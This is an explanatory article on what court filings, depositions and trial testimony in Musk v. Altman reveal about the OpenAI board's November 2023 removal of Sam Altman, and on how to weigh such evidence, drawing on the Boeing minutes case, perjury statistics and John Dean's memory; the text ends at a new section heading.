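# Court records and sworn testimony as evidence of what AI lab boards decided and why

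## The OpenAI board dispute and the records it left

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a week he had reached a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The directors had deliberated in private and gave the public only a few sentences of explanation. Most of what outsiders have since learned about those deliberations comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit Elon Musk brought over a different grievance. Lawyers in that case could compel directors and executives to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Statements to the US Congress add a little more.

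### The board and its crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, so the directors' duty was to the charitable mission and not to investors. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat.

The board had six members in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were independent directors, meaning they were not employees: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so the independent directors needed a vote from one of the three employees to remove Altman, and Sutskever provided it.

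- 17 November 2023: The four directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also took the chair from Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day. In its announcement the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no particulars. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- 19 November: After a weekend of talks about bringing Altman back, the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.
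- 20 November: Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
- 22 November: OpenAI had an agreement in principle for Altman's return. It announced the deal late on the 21st in San Francisco, which is why accounts give both dates. The new board was to consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.
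- 29 November: Altman formally resumed his post and the new board took over. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their seats.
- 8 March 2024: OpenAI published a short summary of an inquiry into the removal by the law firm WilmerHale, and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors.

D'Angelo is the only one of the six who stayed on the board throughout. The witnesses differ on why the board acted, and their accounts need their own section.

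### Who sued whom

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in February 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August 2024 (No. 4:24-cv-04722). Law360's docket listing, *Musk v. Altman et al*, still classes the federal case under racketeering, although Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the racketeering claims in August 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In the same order, she let OpenAI proceed with its counterclaims. OpenAI (2025) had accused Musk of a campaign of press attacks, harassing lawsuits and a sham offer for its assets.

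The case reached trial in pieces. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the suit went on, because she considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust at all. She also offered an early trial on that core question, given the public interest in it, and expected the case as a whole to be ready only in 2027 or 2028, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* records. So the trial of 2026 covered three claims out of dozens:

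- Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Musk argued that the defendants had shifted the charity's staff and intellectual property into a business.
- Unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants kept benefits which in fairness they should give up. Brockman's stake in OpenAI, he revealed at trial, was worth about $30 billion.
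- Aiding and abetting the breach, against Microsoft.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came without conditions, that OpenAI had spent them long ago, and that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm so long as he controlled it. Press reports put the sum Musk sought from the defendants at between $134 billion and $150 billion, and most described it as money for the nonprofit. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also sought to have Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

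None of these claims required anyone to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. The events of November 2023 came up mostly as evidence about his credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyers repeatedly cited the dismissal to argue that even Altman's own board had not trusted him. They also cited Microsoft's part in his return as a sign that the charity had lost its independence. Toner and McCauley testified about the decision, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

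These purposes shaped what the lawyers asked, and the judge narrowed the subject further. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, reasoning that the trial concerned a charitable trust. So even if safety seldom comes up in the trial testimony, the directors may have discussed it often.

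### The verdict and what it left undecided

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into a liability phase and a remedies phase and made the jury advisory, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. An advisory jury's verdict does not bind the judge. The nine jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses and had hundreds of exhibits, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. They started deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and reached a unanimous verdict before 10:30.

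The jurors found that Musk had brought both main claims after the deadline set by the statute of limitations, so they had no reason to consider their merits. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the alleged breach. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own, immediately dismissed the claims and told the parties that a short written ruling would follow.

Reports disagree about how long Musk had to sue. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives three years, while The Ringer (2026) gives two years for one claim and three for the other. The difference does not matter for the board dispute, because counting back from the federal filing puts the cutoff at August 2021 or August 2022, and the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The jury's decision on the deadline therefore depended on what Musk knew, or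 should have known, well before the crisis began.

The jurors answered only the limitations questions on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). Law360 opened its report by writing that they had "cleared" OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, which could be misread as a finding that the three had done nothing wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes the judge's remark during the trial that the case depended on whom the jurors would believe. But the jurors did not have to choose between the rival accounts of OpenAI's history, and neither they nor the judge made any finding on who told the truth about the board. The verdict therefore does not prove that Altman was candid with the directors, or that he was not.

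Musk announced at once that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, expected to ask the trial court's permission to appeal before it resolved the remaining claims. In the latest report on the appeal, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (26 May 2026), Swift wrote that Musk's lawyers were preparing it and getting ready for a possible second phase on his antitrust claims. The docket would show whether a notice of appeal or a post-trial motion followed. An appeal in this case would be easy to confuse with one that Musk's company xAI filed in the same appeals court in July 2026, in a separate trade-secrets suit against OpenAI (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

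An appeal probably won't settle the board questions either. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeal court will address only a narrow legal point about timing.

### The kinds of record, and how far to trust each

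A lawsuit starts with a complaint that sets out the plaintiff's accusations. The defendant files an answer that admits or denies them and may add counterclaims. In discovery, the next stage, each side can compel documents and testimony from the other side and from third parties. Some witnesses resist. In November 2025, Gonzalez Rogers admonished an OpenAI co-founder, by then a former executive, for contesting an order that forced him to take part.

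Much of the material obtained in discovery stays out of public view. A protective order can limit who may see it, and sealing keeps all or part of a court filing from the public. Privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made for legal advice.

The table ranks the types of evidence that do emerge by how well each can usually show what a board knew, discussed and decided.

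| Rank | Record | What it is | Oath and questioning | What it can show about a board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exhibit written at the time | An email, text, minute or note from the time of the event (a contemporaneous document) that a lawyer shows to a witness or offers as evidence under a number | No oath, but lawyers can question witnesses about it | What its writer knew or asserted on that date |
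| 2 | Live testimony | A witness's answers in open court | Oath; both sides may ask questions | What the witness saw, heard and did, as the witness remembers it |
| 3 | Deposition | Questioning of a witness before trial, with a transcript and often video | Oath; the opposing side's lawyers ask questions, usually with no judge present | The same, often in more detail |
| 4 | Statement to Congress | A written or spoken account for a committee | Sometimes an oath; members may ask questions, but there is no cross-examination by an opposing lawyer | What the speaker chose to put on an official record |
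| 5 | Company summary | A company's own published account of an inquiry or decision | Neither | The company's public position |
| 6 | Complaint and answer | The opening papers of each side | Usually no oath; lawyers sign them | What each side alleges, denies or admits |

A court order belongs outside the ranking because it is the best authority on what the judge decided but weak evidence for almost anything else. On 25 March 2026, for example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled that witnesses could testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's removal, but barred defence witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent firm had investigated independently. The order is evidence of what the jurors were allowed to hear, but it does not show whether the investigation was any good.

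The ranking is only a starting point, because it doesn't account for whether evidence is first-hand (what the witness personally saw or heard) or second-hand (what someone else told the witness). A director who took part in the vote on Altman can give first-hand evidence of the vote. If she repeats what an executive told her about Altman's conduct, her evidence is first-hand about the conversation but second-hand about the conduct. A first-hand answer in a deposition is stronger evidence than a second-hand answer on the witness stand, and even a document from the time may contain only hearsay.

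An exhibit number by itself proves little, because lawyers number documents at depositions to keep track of them. The rules at trial are stricter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required lawyers to get the judge's express permission before showing jurors an exhibit, unless she had admitted it or the parties had agreed it was admissible. The lawyers also had to make admitted exhibits public by three o'clock each day. The jury may consider an admitted document, but its contents can still be wrong.

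Spoken testimony is harder to check. The court streamed live audio from 4 May, a week into the trial, and prohibited recording, according to its notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). A quotation from the stand should therefore trace back to the official transcript or to a reporter who was listening. Reporters also make mistakes. Piedmont Exedra's otherwise careful account wrongly dates Altman's 2023 dismissal to 2024.

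Complaints and answers come last because they contain claims the parties have not yet had to prove. The exception is an admission, which the other side can hold against the party that made it. Musk's fraud claims show how little an accusation establishes by itself. He alleged that OpenAI had duped him into donating $38 million by falsely promising to remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers declined to reject the claims before trial, as Law360 reported, which meant that enough was in dispute for a jury to hear them. Musk dropped them on 25 April, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Anyone can still quote the accusation from the court file, but no jury ever ruled on it. His allegations about November 2023 have a further weakness, since he had left the board more than five years earlier and had no first-hand knowledge of its deliberations.

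## How board material becomes public and what is held back

Company boards meet in private, which the law mostly allows. Directors talk more freely about a chief executive's failings when they don't expect their remarks to be published. They also discuss product plans and takeover offers that a competitor would like to know about, and a judge may see anything they write down if someone sues. Directors therefore owe the company a duty of confidentiality, which usually continues after they leave the board.

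Board minutes typically record who attended, which topics came up, which papers the directors received, what they resolved and how they voted, but seldom who argued what. A company secretary or lawyer usually drafts the minutes after the meeting and the board approves them at a later one, so they are an agreed account rather than a transcript. Conversations outside meetings may leave no minutes. According to the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken on 1 October 2025, Sutskever brought his complaints about Altman to the three independent directors rather than the full board, and he kept those discussions from Altman.

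### Who can demand a board's records

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Section 220 of that state's corporation law lets a shareholder inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since the law was amended in March 2025, this right has mostly covered a defined set of formal records, including minutes and the papers directors received for their decisions, while emails are much harder to get.

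OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders in 2023, so outsiders could not use this route. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could demand records because they supervise charities, but they have no general duty to publish what they read. Both investigated OpenAI's restructuring around October 2025, and neither objected to it. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California kept Delaware's letter of non-objection and the resulting agreement with California from the jury, partly because nobody from either office would testify and face cross-examination.

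A company can also choose to show someone its files, though in practice everyone else needs to get access through a lawsuit. In May 2023, Musk's lawyer Alex Spiro arranged to visit OpenAI's headquarters and review documents about its structure and its relationship with Microsoft, according to *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), a copy of The Verge's running list of trial exhibits.

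### What a court made of Boeing's minutes

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in September 2021, is a clear modern example of a court reading board records closely. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders used section 220 to obtain more than 44,000 documents, then brought a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, against the directors for failing to oversee safety.

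Much of the Boeing stockholders' case rested on what the board's records lacked. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The minutes and agendas showed no regular discussion of safety. The board held its first call about the 2018 crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn inferred that the board had no system for monitoring safety and had ignored the warning of the first crash. She also compared the records with press interviews in which David Calhoun, then the lead director, had said the board met quickly and considered grounding the aircraft, and she concluded that his statements were false on the facts before her.

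Zurn was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. The parties settled for $237.5 million before a trial could test whether the directors had acted in bad faith. But her inference from what was missing in the records was sound, because the shareholders had asked for the board's formal records and Boeing had a strong incentive to hand over any minutes that showed its directors discussing safety. If Boeing did not produce such minutes, they probably did not exist.

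A topic's absence from OpenAI's public court file does not show that the board never discussed it. The litigants chose what to file for a dispute about charitable donations, so a topic may be missing because no lawyer needed it. Much of the material they exchanged was never made public.

### From company files to a court filing

People start filtering the record before any lawsuit exists, when they decide what to write down and what to keep. Sutskever sent his memo on Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and it survived only in copies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a separate case, has accused Musk's company xAI of telling employees to use messaging tools that delete messages automatically. If the accusation is true, discovery can recover those messages only if somebody kept a copy.

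Once a suit is under way, the parties argue about which subjects are relevant and a judge decides. Thomas Hixson, a magistrate judge who handled discovery disputes for Gonzalez Rogers, made most of these decisions in *Musk v. Altman*. In July 2025 he ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal in November 2023. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that he considered them relevant to the charitable trust and fraud claims. He also allowed discovery into alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, according to *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (MLex, 2025).

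In August 2025, Hixson also blocked OpenAI from further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company, including any part Meta had played in it, and ruled that the matter must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The record therefore probably contains little about how the bid came about.

In the next step, production, the side that holds the files searches them and hands over what the other side's requests cover. A document can be left out because the request was badly worded or because that side refused to hand it over. Each produced page normally carries a number whose prefix names whoever produced it. For example, defence exhibit 1049 is the Slack message in which Toner announced Shear's appointment as interim chief executive. Its number begins with "SUTSKEVER", which means that this copy came from Sutskever's files rather than OpenAI's.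 A document gets new numbers as it moves through the case. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an anonymous index, traces OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption from a Microsoft production number to exhibit 24 of a lawyer's declaration, and then to entry 379-95 on the docket.

A company also chooses who testifies on its behalf when the other side questions the company itself. In a copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge found that the company's chosen witness had not prepared properly and that a pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Vague answers from such a witness may reflect poor preparation more than gaps in the company's knowledge.

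Lawyers then hold back whatever they consider privileged. They are supposed to list withheld documents in a privilege log, so the other side at least knows they exist. Lawyers also assert privilege during depositions. When Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked Sutskever which lawyers had the Brockman memo, Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told Sutskever not to reveal anything he had learned from his own counsel. She also stopped him from giving a figure for his OpenAI shares, citing financial privacy. Federal rules let a lawyer block an answer to protect a privilege, to enforce a limit the court has set, or to ask the court to halt or restrict the questioning. Privacy alone is not one of those grounds, so her instruction was open to challenge.

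The protective order can still keep the remaining material secret. The side that supplies material usually marks it confidential without first asking a judge. Agnolucci marked the whole deposition "attorneys' eyes only" at the start, a label that keeps material from the parties themselves as well as the public. Exhibit 19, the Sutskever memo, was restricted further. Sutskever's lawyers kept the marked copy, and Agnolucci said the other parties had agreed to return theirs within three days. Musk's team returned its copies that evening. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, wanted to discuss the matter before returning hers.

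### The pages of Sutskever's deposition

A transcript under a protective order usually becomes public only when someone attaches part of it to a motion. The lawyers filing the motion choose the pages they think will help them win it.

According to press reports, Sutskever's transcript is 365 pages long. The version most people have read, a plain-text copy on the forum LessWrong, has 27 numbered pages in four blocks.

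| Pages | Questioner | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 128–132 | Molo, for Musk | How Sutskever prepared and sent his memo; who holds the Brockman memo |
| 166–169 | Molo | The value of his OpenAI shares in November 2023; the start of a question about Altman's return |
| 300–312 | Eddy, for OpenAI | The board's process; the sources for the memo; contact with Anthropic; the WilmerHale review |
| 349–353 | Molo | His shares and legal fees; the lawyers' closing argument over missing documents |

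That is 7.4 percent of the transcript. The true share is a little higher because some of the numbered pages hold more text than a standard transcript page, but about nine-tenths is missing. The two largest gaps are pages 1 to 127 and pages 170 to 299. Pages 313 to 348 are also missing, starting where Eddy passed the witness to Microsoft's lawyer. The total of 365 pages is plausible because the lawyers were still arguing on page 353 and a transcript normally ends with certificates and similar matter.

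The choice of pages seems to reflect what the lawyers were disputing. After the deposition, Musk's side asked the court for the Brockman memo and for answers about Sutskever's financial interest. The first block covers the memo, the second covers the shares, and the last covers both. The long block of Eddy's questions fits this explanation less well, but it includes a running argument about whether Hixson's July ruling covered the board's process or only the dismissal itself. Eddy, for OpenAI, insisted that the process was relevant, which would have helped anyone arguing that the Brockman memo was relevant too. This explanation is an inference from the contents of the pages, and the motion itself would show whether it is correct.

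These pages are better understood as exhibits in a dispute over a document and a number, though readers have often treated them as Sutskever's account of why the board acted. He may have explained the decision at length in the missing pages.

The posted text also has faults. On page 131 some lines are out of order. Page 168 ends with Molo asking why the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and page 169 contains only a note that no response was recorded, which a court reporter is unlikely to have written. On page 353 Sutskever answers that he "was not aware" of something, but the question is missing. Microsoft's lawyer objected that a protective order covered the subject and Molo withdrew the question, so it was most likely redacted. Anyone quoting the testimony should take the wording and page number from the exhibit on the court's docket.

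At the deposition, Eddy noted for the record that Musk's legal team had given the witness copies of exhibits with passages already highlighted, and that none of the highlighting was in the originals.

### The orders on the Brockman memo

At the end of the deposition, the lawyers disagreed about whether it was over. Molo said it would stay open because Sutskever had not produced the Brockman memo, and that his side had learned of the memo only that day. Agnolucci replied that press reports and one of Molo's exhibits had mentioned it, and that Musk's lawyers had never asked for it.

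Hixson sided with Musk, and by 17 October 2025 he had ordered Sutskever to turn over the memo and sit for a second deposition about his stake in OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) quotes his reasoning that the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no basis to know they could obtain it until Sutskever testified. He also thought the memo was relevant. The MLex summary wrongly describes Brockman as the memo's author, when he was the executive it complained about. The Logic's *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* reports that Hixson dismissed the argument that Sutskever's finances were private.

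Sutskever limited what he would say at the second deposition and attached conditions to the memo (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now*). His lawyers offered to let Musk's side review the document under strict confidentiality, and argued that Hixson's order was clearly wrong and ignored earlier agreements about the scope of the subpoena. Musk asked for contempt proceedings. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Hixson refused on 29 October because his order had set no firm deadline, but gave Sutskever until 5 November to comply unless the district court intervened.

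On 31 October, MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had upheld Hixson's order to produce the memo. She agreed with his analysis and found that he had not acted contrary to law. In passing, she described the memo as one that the board "reviewed before firing Sam Altman". That is good evidence that the memo was part of the background to the decision, though a judge's description in a discovery order is not a finding about how much weight the directors gave it.

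None of this made the memo public. An order to produce a document requires its holder to give it to the other side's lawyers, and the protective order still applies once they have it.

### Unsealing and trial

Far more material became public when the parties argued over whether the case should go to trial. On 17 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment, asking Gonzalez Rogers to decide several claims without a jury, and the public version of its motion had redactions. Federal courts in the western states apply a stricter test for sealing documents at this stage than in discovery disputes. A party that wants to seal a document must give compelling reasons, because the public has a strong interest in seeing the evidence on which a judge may decide a case. Under the court's local rules, the side that marked a document confidential must justify sealing it, even if its opponent filed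 it.

Heath (2026) wrote in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* on 16 January that the court had unsealed thousands of pages the week before, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley. His list does not include D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on throughout.

The January release contained more than the pages posted on LessWrong. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes an exchange, missing from those pages, in which Sutskever explained why he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal. On Agnolucci's instruction, Sutskever had declined to value his shares, but the release included a November 2023 message in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated the cost of buying out employees. His estimate was $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion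 with them, which put those shares at about $4 billion.

Evidence unsealed in one lawsuit can end up in another. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reports that passages from Brockman's private journal became public in the same round of filings. In the copyright suit, the magistrate judge later granted the plaintiffs' motion to compel production of the journal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Musk and OpenAI have also excerpted the journal differently. Musk's filing quoted a line from the notes of 6 November 2017 as an admission that the co-founders wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* printed a longer extract, which reads as a running record of several people's remarks. OpenAI had its own reasons for choosing where to begin and end, so its version is not neutral either.

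In March 2026 Gonzalez Rogers denied most of the requests in two sets of motions to seal material in pretrial filings, and she let Musk redact a single sentence. She allowed Microsoft to seal parts of an expert's testimony about a family lawsuit and postponed a decision on competitively sensitive passages in another expert's deposition.

Testimony was filtered differently at trial. Lawyers who want to play a recorded deposition mark the passages they intend to use, and the other side can ask to add passages that fairness requires. The judge then removes whatever the rules of evidence exclude. Gonzalez Rogers, for instance, barred passages of McCauley's deposition that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal. She ruled them hearsay because no trial witness had written the article. She allowed testimony about an *Economist* article that McCauley and Toner had written.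 Jurors therefore heard less than the transcript contains, and a reader who has only the trial clips is missing the same passages.

She also let lawyers ask to use excluded material if they wanted to challenge a witness's credibility or if the other side had raised the subject first. The jury may therefore still have heard evidence that she ruled inadmissible, and such a ruling doesn't affect whether the public can read the evidence.

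The jury saw Murati's testimony as a video deposition on 6 May (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Sutskever testified in person on 11 May (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). His two sworn accounts, given seven months apart, can therefore be compared.

### Which memos and minutes are public

Parts of the Sutskever memo are public because lawyers read them aloud. The posted deposition pages include its opening charge against Altman, several section headings and a few sentences. Eddy referred to pages by the last digits of their production numbers and called page 529 the second page, so the memo begins at 528. By that numbering, the two lawyers referred to at least 11 of its 52 pages, usually for only a line or two. The excerpts show what kind of document it was and where some of its claims came from, but readers cannot use them to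 judge the strength of the screenshots that make up much of it.

Much less of the Brockman memo is public. The deposition and the court orders establish that Sutskever wrote it, that it criticised Brockman, that he sent it to the board, and that his lawyers kept a copy. The posted pages do not quote any of it.

*Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* lists no OpenAI board minutes and neither memo among the exhibits released by 1 May 2026. Murati and Sutskever had not yet testified by then, so any exhibits their lawyers used would have come later. The 6 May release added the employees' letter to the board and Murati's texts with Nadella, which record outside pressure on the directors but not what the directors told one another. The most formal board document mentioned in the March order is a set of resolutions connected with the WilmerHale review. Musk's lawyers attached it to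 a motion, but Gonzalez Rogers saw no basis for showing it to the jury.

Extracts from one memo and a description of the other are known to be public. A claim that either memo, or any set of minutes, has been released in full needs an exhibit number or docket entry to support it. Searching the trial exhibits for "Exhibit 19" won't settle this, because exhibit numbers change between deposition and trial. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* article that Molo showed Sutskever as Exhibit 20 became plaintiff's exhibit 324.

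### A checklist for omissions

- Write down the page numbers of any transcript excerpt and list the gaps before reading the testimony.
- Find the motion to which the excerpt was an exhibit. What its authors wanted from the judge usually explains the choice of pages.
- Look for answers without questions, blacked-out lines and instructions not to answer, then search later filings for the same fact from another source.
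- Check the prefix on the production number to see whose files the document came from. Someone else may hold a fuller copy.
- If one side quotes a sentence, read the other side's version of the passage, and the original if it is on the docket.
- Treat silence as evidence only if someone had to search the place where the record would have been, and had a reason to produce it.

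## Judging a sworn witness: interest, memory and the purpose of the question

Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* testified under oath, so a deliberate lie could send them to prison. The general federal perjury statute sets a maximum sentence of five years for anyone who takes an oath and then willfully states something material "which he does not believe to be true", according to the text reproduced by TRAC, a Syracuse University data project. A second statute covers false statements in federal court proceedings, and prosecutors who use it do not have to meet the older law's two-witness requirement (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1749* explains that both laws cover false testimony in civil depositions. Sutskever therefore ran much the same legal risk at his deposition as he did before the jury seven months later.

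Sworn witnesses also face questions from lawyers who want to prove them wrong and have the company's emails. A witness may have to explain an old text message line by line, while a podcast guest can misdescribe it with little risk of being challenged.

Because of the words "does not believe", though, a witness who is sincerely mistaken commits no crime, and neither does one who gives a true answer to a slightly different question. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and follow up.

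"I don't recall" is an even safer answer, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness did recall. Sutskever could not remember when D'Angelo had asked him for a memo on Altman, or exactly what D'Angelo had said. Molo asked for his best recollection anyway, and Sutskever said D'Angelo had asked him something like whether he had screenshots. He may well have been doing his best, but in the public pages the account of an important step towards the dismissal depends on his partial memory of one question.

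### How often prosecutors charge perjury

Perjury is rarely prosecuted, as far as anyone can tell. *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) collects the figures that circulated during President Clinton's impeachment. Federal prosecutors filed 49,655 cases in 1997, and 87 of them, less than 0.2 percent, were for perjury. Such counts usually list a defendant only under the most serious charge, so they miss perjury charged alongside something worse. They can also overstate enforcement. California's 4,000 or so perjury arrests suggested that it prosecuted perjury far more seriously, but Sanchirico found that most came from one county, which routinely added perjury to welfare fraud charges and later dropped it.

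Federal prosecutions for perjury in civil cases happen, but rarely, and nobody seems to have a good count of them. When a lawyer challenged journalists in 1998 to find one in the previous hundred years, a *Washington Post* reporter found more than 25 in a quick search. More recent figures cover perjury of every kind. In fiscal 2026, TRAC counted two new prosecutions under the general statute up to May and two under the court-proceedings statute up to March. By comparison, federal prosecutors charged 4,221 defendants in the district courts in June alone, according to TRAC's *Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026).

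The evidence on how often witnesses lie is poor. Sanchirico found that almost all commentators thought tampering with evidence was common, but that hardly any systematic research supported them. The still-repeated claim that nearly 90 percent of parties in paternity suits admitted lying under oath comes from a 1954 study by two managers of a company that sold lie-detector tests.

A director who shades an answer is therefore unlikely to face charges. The more immediate danger is an opposing lawyer with the right email.

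### John Dean and the tapes

Even a witness who is trying to tell the truth can get a meeting badly wrong. In June 1973 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's former counsel, testified to the Senate Watergate committee. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings, and some writers called him a human tape recorder. The committee then learned that conversations in the Oval Office had been recorded. *John Dean's Memory*, by the psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981), compares Dean's testimony with the transcripts to test his recall. It covers the two conversations in his testimony for which an apparently unedited transcript was available.

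The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before Dean testified. A grand jury had just indicted only seven men, which meant the White House cover-up was working. Dean told the senators that Nixon opened the meeting by praising his work and said he was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Nixon said neither thing in that part of the meeting. Dean also recalled warning that the matter might one day unravel, but he had actually predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser concluded that Dean was remembering the meeting as it should have gone.

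Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 much better. That was when he told Nixon that a cancer was growing close to the presidency. He spent the first hour delivering a report he had prepared, and his testimony captured the gist of it. But he embellished his own words, telling the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president. He barely mentioned the rest of the meeting, after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, joined them. He also moved Nixon's remarks about raising a million dollars for blackmailers to a meeting eight days earlier, whose transcript contains no such remarks. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair to make one of them. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote that passage as an example of the rich detail that drew memory researchers to Dean.

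Yet Dean was right on the main point, that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it and wanted it to succeed. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for this kind of memory, which feels like a single episode but condenses many similar ones.

Two conversations can't show how often witnesses err, and Neisser guessed that Dean's ambition and self-regard made him err more than most. But the OpenAI witnesses had longer to forget than Dean did. Sutskever gave his deposition more than 22 months after the board dismissed Altman, and the witnesses who appeared live at trial testified about 30 months after. A witness's memory of a November 2023 board call is probably good enough to establish that the call took place, what it was about and which side people took. It is much weaker evidence of the exact words or the order of events, and weakest when the witness remembers having given a wise warning.

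When Sutskever testified, Eddy asked whether he recalled Toner telling employees that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever did, but he said the remark came in a meeting with executives, gave it as "something to the effect of", and thought Toner had put it even more directly. The wording in the question was Eddy's, so it should not be quoted as Toner's.

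The directors' case against Altman was also about a pattern. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former board members testified to a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". On Neisser's account, people remember patterns best. The tapes confirmed the pattern Dean described, but there are no tapes of Altman's dealings with the board. Several people can also share a firm impression because they got it from the same person, and Sutskever relied heavily on Murati.

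### What the witnesses stood to gain or lose

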